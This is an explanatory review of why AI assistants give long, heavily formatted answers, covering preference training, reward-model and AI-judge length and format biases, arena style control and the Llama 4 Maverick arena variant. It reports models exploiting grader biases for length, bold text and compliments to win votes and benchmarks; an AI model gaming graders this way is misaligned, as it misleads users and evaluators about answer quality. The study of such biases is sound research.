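# Long answers and heavy formatting in AI assistants: character traits or products of the grader?

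## The habits, how preference training works, and the competing explanations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tend to write long answers with headers, bold phrases and bullet lists, often where a person would reply in a sentence or two. The people and programs whose judgements guide their training tend to prefer such answers. Researchers noticed the growth in length in the early 2020s, when they began to train language models on human preferences, and its cause is still unsettled. One view attributes the habits to a character that the model has learned from human writing. Other views are that the habits could come from flawed scoring, the training algorithm or a decision by the developer, without any such character being involved.

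Take the question of why humans crave sugar. A plain answer needs two sentences:

Sugar supplies quick energy, and for most of human history it was scarce, so people with a taste for it were more likely to survive. The taste remains even though sugar is now cheap and easy to find.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, print the answer that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the company Anthropic, gave to the same question. Shortened and reworded, it looks like this:

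> #### Evolutionary reasons
>
> **Survival:** A liking for sugar helped early humans because:
> - ripe fruit gave fast energy when food was short
> - sweet plants were seldom poisonous
>
> **Reward:** After a bite of something sweet:
> - the brain releases dopamine, which feels good
> - the pleasure teaches people to come back for more
>
> #### The modern mismatch
>
> Sugar is no longer rare, but human biology has not caught up. That is why moderation takes effort.

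Marks and colleagues were interested in the wording because Claude wrote of "our ancestors" as though it were human. The question here is why Claude used that layout and wrote at that length.

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured the excess length of answers to simple questions. For each of 304 prompts, they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and sufficient. An answer's score is the number of characters by which it exceeds that minimum, or zero if it does not. For "What is the capital of Australia?" the minimum would be "Canberra", eight characters, so a 200-character answer that also discusses Sydney and Melbourne would score 192. The method works only where people agree on what is enough, and the team rewrote or dropped prompts that caused repeated disagreement. It would not work for the sugar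 question, which has no agreed minimum.

These counts cover the text that the user sees. Many current models also produce reasoning before they answer, which the user often does not see. The length of that reasoning has separate causes, such as training that rewards correct final answers in mathematics and programming, and a model can reason for pages before giving a one-word answer.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

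Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict how a document continues. The documents include books, news articles, code and forum threads. A base model can already serve as a rough assistant. If a developer gives it a transcript of a user talking to a helpful assistant, and the transcript stops where the assistant's next reply should begin, a helpful reply is a likely continuation. Marks and colleagues mention an early experiment that prompted a base model with fourteen sample conversations. The style of such replies comes from the model's training text and the samples in its prompt, since no one has yet scored its answers.

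In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example answers, written by people or other models, and trains the network to make those answers more probable. The model can pick up a style at this stage too. If the examples are long and full of bullets, the model will learn to write that way.

Next, the developer gathers preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled to show which answer won but not why. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used three public collections whose labels came from different sources. In one, human annotators had compared answers to questions that call for long replies. In another, the winner was whichever StackExchange answer had more upvotes. In the third, a language model wrote both answers, and the losing one came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

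Asking people to judge every answer would be slow, so developers usually train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is one kind of grader. Other graders are people, and AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better of two answers. Reward models commonly learn from pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

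$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(R(A)-R(B)))}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 0.5 higher, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and 1/1.61 is about 0.62, so A is predicted to win 62% of the time. Training adjusts the network until the recorded winners get high probabilities.

The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A more serious limit on what a reward model can learn from the labels is that many different scoring rules fit them. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that an irrelevant feature can therefore be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If annotators care about completeness, and complete answers are usually longer, a reward model that rewards length will predict most of their choices about as well as one that rewards completeness.

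The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over answers, writes replies to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Left alone, this process can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. In the usual notation, with x for the prompt and y for the answer, training maximises

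$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model before this step (normally the SFT model), and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The number β sets the price. A small β lets the reward change the model a great deal, and a large one holds it close to where it began. The whole procedure, from human preferences to the finished policy, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Two common algorithms for the final step are PPO and GRPO. They differ mainly in how they decide whether an answer did better than expected: PPO trains an extra network to predict the score, while GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares them with each other.

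A third algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It works on the preference pairs themselves and raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one. The mathematics is still that of Bradley and Terry, with an implicit reward in place of R:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO's implicit reward for an answer is large when the trained model makes that answer much more probable than the starting model did. DPO trains without a separate reward model, but someone or something must still choose the better answer in each pair. In a DPO experiment in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used a reward model for this. They sampled five answers to each prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked.

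### When a preference for length or format is a bias

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score an answer higher for being longer, with quality held fixed. Format bias is the same tendency for lists, headers, bold text, emojis or links. The difficult part of both definitions is holding quality fixed.

The condition is fairly easy to meet for format. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained formatting such as bold text, removed it, left everything else alone, and had a grader choose between the two versions. An unbiased grader should pick the bold version about 50% of the time. The share of comparisons that a version wins is its win rate, and the distance of that rate from 50% measures the bias. One could still object that bold text sometimes helps a reader find the main point, so the two versions are not quite equal in quality.

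The effect of length is harder to isolate, because longer answers usually contain more content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content with two kinds of answer pairs. In padded pairs, the longer answer is the shorter one plus filler. In truncated pairs, the shorter answer is a complete answer cut off partway. A judge that scores only on length picks the longer answer in both kinds. A judge that scores on quality also picks the complete answer over the truncated one, but it calls the padded pair a tie or prefers the version without filler. Only the padded pairs distinguish these judges, so a preference for complete answers over truncated ones is not evidence of length bias.

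*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics as another way to hold quality fixed, because a correct solution can be very short or several hundred words long. The paper allows a reward model to respond to length, as long as wordiness alone does not lead it to score a wrong answer above a right one. Some newer reward models overcorrect for length bias and mark long answers down.

Under Lamparth and colleagues' general definition, a feature is spurious if the expected true quality of an answer does not depend on it, for a given prompt and with all other measured features held fixed. They add that length may not be spurious in this sense, because it often goes along with quality in real data.

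Length and structure can be real merits. The longer answer about sugar mentions dopamine and poisonous plants, which the short one leaves out, and a student writing an essay might well want both. Numbered steps help someone who is installing software. Singhal and colleagues, who strongly criticize the effects of RLHF, grant that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", since longer text can be more informative. What people want also depends on the question. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events, and complex ones only when the event called for them. So the fact that people choose the longer of two answers more often than not does not by itself establish a bias.

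### Four explanations

The persona selection model is the fullest statement of the idea that an assistant's habits belong to a character. According to Marks and colleagues, a base model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, because predicting human text requires it. These include real people, fictional people, and AI systems from fact and fiction. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The formal version in *The Persona Selection Model* treats every training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Rewarding the answer y to the prompt x gives more weight to versions of the character that would have given y and less to those that would not. Under this model, one predicts what an AI assistant will do by asking what this character would do. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the character explains everything, and they leave open how much it explains.

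This account could explain long, structured answers roughly as follows. Human writing includes the work of many conscientious experts, consultants and technical writers, who often produce thorough, well-organised documents. Training teaches the model that the Assistant is knowledgeable and eager to help. The model would then adopt bullets and headers as part of that personality, even if no one rewarded them in particular.

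The second explanation is that the grader causes these habits, and a model can acquire them without any idea of a thorough expert. If a reward model scores answers slightly higher for length or bold text, the policy will learn to produce more of both, because it trains on its own answers and the reward model's scores for them. Zhang and colleagues argue that format is especially prone to this because changing an answer's format is much easier than improving its content. They also note that the bias need not be an error in the reward model. People may really like lists, and training can still make the model use them far more than is helpful.

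The training algorithm, rather than the grader, may also make answers longer, although Singhal and colleagues trace most of the growth to reward models. They report that earlier researchers had seen answers grow longer after RLHF and had largely dismissed the growth as an artifact of PPO. An algorithm could have this effect if its updates treated long and short answers unequally. For example, when it averages the penalty for a bad answer over all the words, each word of a long bad answer gets a lighter penalty than each word of a short one. But PPO can hardly be the only cause, because the wordiness that Lamparth and colleagues describe also appears after DPO.

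Finally, the developer may have wanted answers of this kind. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists personality and style among the defaults covered by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) explains why a default is unavoidable. When a user asks only for code, the assistant must either explain its work in detail or just provide code that runs, and the developer has to choose which. One default in OpenAI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing the Model Spec*, was "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". A later OpenAI summary mentioned "neat bullet points" as an example of appropriate style.

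Anthropic's recent system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation, discourages long answers and heavy formatting. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) calls for "focused, brief, and concise" responses, the minimum formatting needed for clarity, and no formatting in friendly or emotional chats. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model used to do before someone told it to stop. If that is right, Anthropic was working against habits it did not want in its chat product, but the prompt does not show what the company had rewarded in training.

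*What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares that prompt with the one for Fable 5, which discouraged bullets more strongly. Breunig complains that Fable 5 avoided bullets but still wrote in lists, packing curt points into dense paragraphs, and partly blames the older prompt for giving no reason for the rule. This is one reader's impression. If it is right, a developer can get rid of bullet characters much more easily than the habit of writing in separate points.

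Each explanation leads one to expect something different:

| Source of the habits | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|
| A character learned from human text | Base models already write this way when they continue an assistant's dialogue, and the habits strengthen or weaken along with the character's other traits |
| The grader's bias | Graders favour the longer or more formatted of two otherwise equal answers, and correcting the grader weakens the habits |
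| The training algorithm | Answers grow longer even when the grader is neutral about length, and by different amounts when different algorithms train on the same data |
| The developer's design | The developer's guidelines ask for such answers, and the habits change when the guidelines change |

All four explanations can be partly true of the same model. A developer might tell annotators to reward thorough answers, and the annotators, short of time, might take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model would learn that shortcut, the training algorithm would amplify it, and the base model might already have a style that the policy could adopt. Whether to call the result a bias or a design that went too far would then be partly a matter of taste.

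Some observations will also fit more than one row of the table. For example, the grader explanation and the persona selection model both predict that answers will get shorter if a laboratory removes the length preference from its training data. The persona selection model predicts this because it treats training data as evidence about the Assistant, so training on shorter preferred answers should produce a terser Assistant. The more useful cases are those where the explanations make different predictions, such as a habit that appears before any grader has scored an answer, or padding that no conscientious expert would write.

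## What people and AI judges choose: statistics from votes and preference data

If graders are the source of long, heavily formatted answers, they must favour such answers. The easiest way to check is to measure whether the winning answers were longer than the losing ones in public collections of preference data and votes, which contain hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

### Winners and losers in preference data

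Singhal and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. If length were unrelated to the labels, the rule would be right half the time. It was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, which has human labels, 59.6% on StackExchange answers, and 63.1% on RLCD, which a language model wrote.

These figures are modest, but so is the accuracy of a trained reward model. On WebGPT, the team's standard reward model agreed with the labels 61.5% of the time, so a rule that doesn't use the answers' content achieves about half of the reward model's improvement over the 50% expected by chance.

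The RLCD figure is the highest, but the losing answers came from prompts that asked for unhelpful replies, and a model given that instruction evidently tends to write less. The figure is therefore not evidence of anyone's preferences. A reward model trained on such pairs can still learn to reward length.

Zhang and colleagues compared the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in two datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a gap of 20%. In about 170,000 judgements that GPT-4 made for AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239 words, a gap of 36%. People and GPT-4 both tended to choose answers with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger.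 GPT-4 also tended to choose answers with emojis and links, but people did not.

The two sets of judgements cover different prompts and different answers, so the judge may explain only part of the wider gap. In AlpacaEval, every answer was compared with one by GPT-4. If GPT-4's answers were both better and longer than most of the others, the gap would be wide under any judge.

The questions a developer asks the judge may matter too. In UltraFeedback, another collection judged by GPT-4, the model rated each answer separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average rating decided the winner. Winning answers averaged 198 words and losing answers 175, a gap of only 13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specific questions about content reduce the influence of format on the result.

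*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers in its data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, a bias it calls "consistent but modest", and that length alone could not separate the two. Singhal and colleagues' percentages are compatible with this. A rule that is right 56% of the time predicts any single comparison poorly, but a model trained on many thousands of comparisons could still learn it.

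### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Averages like these reflect both the voters' tastes and the quality of the models. If the strongest model also writes the longest answers, longer answers will win even if no voter cares about length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes style control, a method the organisers of Chatbot Arena used in 2024 to try to separate these two influences.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model one strength, whereas a reward model gives every answer its own score. Each vote becomes a row of data with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. A logistic regression then finds the strengths that best predict which model won each vote.

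Style control adds four numbers to each row: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold elements and lists. Raw differences would be misleading, because 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The method therefore divides each difference by the sum:

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

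With answers of 520 and 500 tokens the fraction is about 0.02, and with answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33. The normalisation then puts the four features on a common scale. The full regression is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\right) $$

where σ is the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability in the Bradley–Terry formula, the β's are the models' strengths, and γ holds one coefficient for each style feature. The regression estimates all of them together. Ranking the models by β alone then amounts to asking how they would fare if their answers matched in length and formatting.

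In the 2024 votes, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, an answer that was one standard deviation longer on this scale would win about 56% of the time. One standard deviation more headers would raise an even chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

The coefficients for formatting are small partly because answers with more formatting also tend to be longer, so the regression splits their shared association with votes between length and formatting. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold from 0.019 to 0.056.

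After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. Controlling for length alone lifted Opus only to 14th, but controlling for formatting alone lifted it to 8th, so a feature with a small average effect can still lower a plain-looking model's rank by many places.

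*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers in each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length hardly changed, at 0.2381, and those for headers, lists and bold were 0.0290, 0.0201 and 0.0135. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.0285, about the same as headers. The coefficient for emojis was −0.0039, practically zero, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favors emojis but people do not. With the new control, Claude 3.7 rose, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

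### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, first assumed the rating was for the released model, then noticed that Meta's announcement credited it to an "experimental chat version". Arena's organisers soon said, in a statement Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version and changed their rules.

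*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how the two versions differed. The Arena version stood out most for its verbosity, followed by its bold and italic text and its enthusiastic tone. It also used more personal pronouns and complimented the user on the question more often.

The experimental version dropped from second to fifth place with style control on, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If these ranks are roughly comparable, length and formatting account for only a few of the places between the two versions. The warmer tone may account for some of the rest, and the experimental version may also have been better at conversation.

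Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). A company that tests many variants and publishes the best score will tend to pick the one voters like most, even if it never trains on their votes. Training on Arena data also helps. In the team's experiment, it roughly doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles Arena's prompts. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, as they disclose.

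The case is strong evidence that a developer will adjust a model to its graders and that the adjusted model will be wordier and more heavily formatted. It is less clear whether the model's character changed. Someone who favours the persona selection model could say it did, because length and bold text changed together with enthusiasm, friendliness and compliments. But the same traits could also have changed because Meta rewarded each one separately.

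### Correcting an AI judge for length

AlpacaEval replaces Arena's voters with an AI judge. The tested model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate what that win rate would be if the two answers always had the same length.

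They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past decisions. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts that the judge prefers the model's answer with probability

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta \text{len}}{\text{std}(\Delta \text{len})}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ's stand for the general quality of the two models. The middle term is the effect of the length difference, Δlen, and tanh flattens it so that a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, since a baseline may be much better at code than at other tasks. The corrected score is the average prediction over all the instructions with Δlen set to zero. A model compared with itself still scores 50%.

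Dubois and colleagues then tried to move the scores with a one-line instruction. They told each model either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still including everything necessary. These are the resulting win rates for two of the models, in per cent:

| Model and score | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
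| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The instruction changed GPT-4 Turbo's original score by 41 points and its corrected score by 10. Some of the 41 points may not be bias, since a model that tries to give more detail may well give more useful detail. But the original score almost tripled, and asking a model to elaborate is unlikely to improve its answers that much.

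The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to human opinion. Across 38 models, its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). Arena did not yet have style control, so its ranking still reflected any preference voters had for longer answers. Removing the length effect from GPT-4's judgements nevertheless improved their agreement with the voters, most likely because length influenced GPT-4 much more than it influenced people, as Zhang and colleagues' averages also suggest.

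Models with short answers gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places. The leading models that lost places were mostly open models that had gone through preference training and wrote longer answers than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues see this as consistent with such models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

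### Votes from 2025 and 2026

Arena's voters come to a website to compare models, so they may not resemble ordinary users. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers people who were already using a chat application, which occasionally asked them to compare their current model's reply with another's. About 60% of them made three comparisons or fewer. However, 89% had a college degree and their median age was 31, so they were not representative of the public.

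They favoured long answers too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% (the remaining 13% or so were probably ties). Controlling for length alone dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth place and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Its replies often lacked Markdown, the plain-text marks that an application turns into headers, bold text and lists.

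Voters' preference for longer answers varies with the question. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web. The length coefficient was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for questions that ask for a single fact. Voters seem to reward length less when a long answer is less useful, as when someone only wants to know a date.

The largest of these collections is French. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They report changes in the odds of winning for each standard deviation of a feature, and the figure for bold text depends heavily on what else is in the regression:

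- With bold as the only style feature, the odds rose by 27.0%.
- With headers, lists, emojis and code blocks included, they rose by 19.0%.
- With length, readability and vocabulary included as well, they rose by 11.0%.

In the last of these regressions, length raised the odds by 8.3%, and lists had no clear effect of their own. An 11% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance to about 52.6%. Varied vocabulary, which people rarely complain about in AI assistants, had a stronger association than either bold or length, at 16.8%.

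Length mattered much more among short answers (44.6% per standard deviation in the shorter half of the data) than among long ones (6.3% in the longer half). Readers who want enough information and don't care about length beyond that would produce this pattern, but it could equally come from readers who judge by appearance and notice a difference only when one answer looks skimpy.

Bold text also raised the odds less in conversations with several turns (3.1%) than in those where the user asked only one question (15.8%). People who continue a conversation may pay more attention to content. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

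In October 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on assistants that ten AI agents had trained from the same base model. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The share was 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These are the highest such figures in this section, but some of the short answers were probably inadequate, since the lowest-rated model gave answers of under 150 characters about a fifth of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that people preferred complete and detailed answers.

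They also estimated style coefficients by Arena's method (Arena itself, they note, has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025). This allows a rough comparison across the years:

| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Miroyan and colleagues, spring 2025 | 0.334 | – | – | – |
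| Huang and colleagues, first round, 2026 | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round, 2026 | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

The last two rows are weak evidence of a shift in taste from length to lists, because they rest on only 795 and 1,096 votes and the estimates are imprecise. In the first round, the interval for length includes zero, and the coefficient for bold vanished from one round to the next. It is safer to conclude that voters in every collection leaned towards longer or more formatted answers, and that the split between length and formatting is unstable.

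### Length and the information it carries

Like reward models, these regressions have trouble separating the effect of length from the effect of the content that comes with it. LMSYS gives the example of a hard reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. A length coefficient of 0.249 could therefore come from voters who care only about substance or from voters who hardly read the answers.

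Scale AI controlled for loading time as well as length and formatting, and found that people preferred answers that took longer to arrive. The company guesses that users subconsciously take a delay as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that some other cause may be missing from the regression. Delay had a positive coefficient even though hardly anyone enjoys waiting, so a positive coefficient for length is weak evidence that people like length.

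Citations come closer to separating appearance from substance, because a citation that does not support its claim adds little information. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited web page supported the claim beside it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285), which suggests that some voters respond to the look of thoroughness. But an answer with many irrelevant citations may also have covered more ground, and the team describes its analysis as purely correlational.

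If good models tend to write fuller and better-organised answers, controlling for style will also remove part of their real advantage. Zilinskas and colleagues checked for this by comparing Compar:IA's rankings with capability tests that do not depend on anyone's preferences. Their full correction moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, with GPT-5.3 rising 43 and gpt-oss-120b falling 48. If it had removed only the effect of presentation, the new ranking should have matched the capability tests better. On the broadest of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 for the raw ranking to 0.703 after controlling for formatting and 0.635 after the full correction.

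Few models appeared in both the arena and the tests, and the differences between the raw and formatting-controlled rankings were all within the range of chance. The result counts against the common assumption that a style-controlled ranking is closer to a ranking by ability, but it does not prove that the correction removed real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

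A length correction can also go wrong because it estimates how answers that no model wrote would score. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only the especially good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression attributed the short answers' losses to their length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The altered set's win rate was 3.7% before correction, and a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. The published version limits how much the regression can attribute to length, which lowered the figure to 12.2%.

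Zilinskas and colleagues point out that answering the question takes an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. More votes of the same kind would not answer it.

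## Controlled tests of reward models and AI judges

Controlled tests use counterfactual pairs, two answers that differ only in the feature under test. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared answers with and without formatting. They made 200 such pairs for each of six features, using open models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. Seven graders then chose between the versions, with a tie counted as half a win.

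An unbiased grader should give the formatted version a win rate near 50%, whether it calls every pair a tie or picks at random. With 200 pairs, random choice would give a figure between about 43% and 57% nineteen times out of twenty. These are the win rates of the formatted version for six of the graders, in per cent:

| Grader | Type | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
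| Skywork-Critic | AI judge trained for the task | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |
| ArmoRM | reward model | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
| FsfairX | reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | reward model | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |
| Zephyr | implicit reward of a DPO model | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 58 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured the formatted version for every feature. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of an answer separately, chose the bold version 98% of the time but had no detectable preference for lists. The graders do not share a general preference for decoration, since some favoured answers without emojis. ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias all started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, yet they chose the emoji version 55%, 15% and 28% of the time, respectively. These preferences therefore cannot come only from the underlying language model.

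A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. A reward model almost never gives two different texts the same score, so even a tiny difference decides which one wins. If it added 0.01 points for bold text every time, the bold version of an answer would beat the plain version 100% of the time, but it would lose to any answer that was slightly better in some other way. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which bold text led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content, but they do not estimate how common such cases are.

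### A hundred biased examples

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much biased data it takes to give a reward model such a preference. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which one answer was rated clearly higher, and removed every example that contained the format being tested. A reward model trained on the rest chose the list version 51% of the time and the bold version 57.5%. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

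With 0.7% of such data, or about 500 pairs, the preference for lists rose to 77.5% and the preference for bold to 88%. For lists, most of the change came from the first hundred pairs or so (0.14% of the data), which raised the win rate to 71.5%. The win rate for bold rose more slowly, to 61% after the first hundred pairs and 66% after 250.

The answers in each added training pair differed only in a list, so the list was the only thing the reward model could learn from. In ordinary preference data, the winner differs from the loser in many ways, and formatting gets only part of the credit. The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the added training pairs. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can pick up a format bias from very few examples, but not how much bias it would pick up from a typical dataset.

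The 57.5% preference for bold is barely outside the range of chance. No examples with bold text remained in the data, so the reward model could not have learned this preference directly from the labels. It had started as Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant that already used a lot of bold text, and may have kept some of that preference. If so, the grader's bias and the assistant's habit have a common source, and the grader is not an outside influence on an otherwise neutral model.

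### How reward models come to rely on length

To study how a reward model learns to prefer long answers, Singhal and colleagues tracked every training pair over several passes through the data. They measured the model's confidence on each pair as the winning answer's score minus the losing answer's, averaged over all passes except the first. A large positive value means the model confidently picked the right answer, and a large negative value means it confidently picked the wrong one.

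For most training pairs, the gap between the reward models' scores for the two answers stayed close to zero. The models never learned to tell which answer was preferred in those pairs, so the minority with confident predictions may have had an outsized effect on what they learned.

Singhal and colleagues then sorted the pairs by the model's confidence and checked how often the longer answer won in each group. The longer answer usually won when the model was confidently right, and the shorter one usually won when it was confidently wrong, which means the model had usually scored the longer answer higher in both cases. The relation was regular across the whole range of confidence and strongest on WebGPT.

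The finished reward models depended heavily on length. Across eight sampled answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD. For WebGPT, length alone could therefore account for about half of the variation in scores among answers to the same question (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

WebGPT has the highest correlation even though its labels favour the longer answer least often, probably because the model learned little else from that dataset. Its accuracy there was far lower than on StackExchange, where it was 70% and the correlation was lowest. Length is easy for a network to detect and predicts the preferred answer slightly more often than not, so it can dominate when other signals are weak.

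Content could still explain part of the correlation. The team also built the reward models in 2023, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama and less carefully prepared data than developers use now.

### Comparing graders with people

A grader that favours lists may be reflecting what its users prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving the same counterfactual pairs to graders and to people. The study covered five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The graders were four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

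Adding a list to an answer without changing anything else is harder than deleting bold text, because a language model has to rewrite the answer and will make other changes too. The team therefore used two rewrites, the first to add the feature and the second to remove it again, and had the graders compare them. Since both versions had been rewritten, any general change of wording should appear in both.

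The graders chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the majority of three human judges on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half expected by chance.

But most of that disagreement had little to do with format. The reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. For lists, the reward models and the human judges chose the structured version about equally often and disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. Disagreement over length fell in between but was still substantial. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

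On this evidence, people mostly share the models' preference for lists. Participants may have favored lists partly because they were instructed to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses" and to justify each choice in writing. An ordinary user who glances at an answer might care less about lists, or possibly more.

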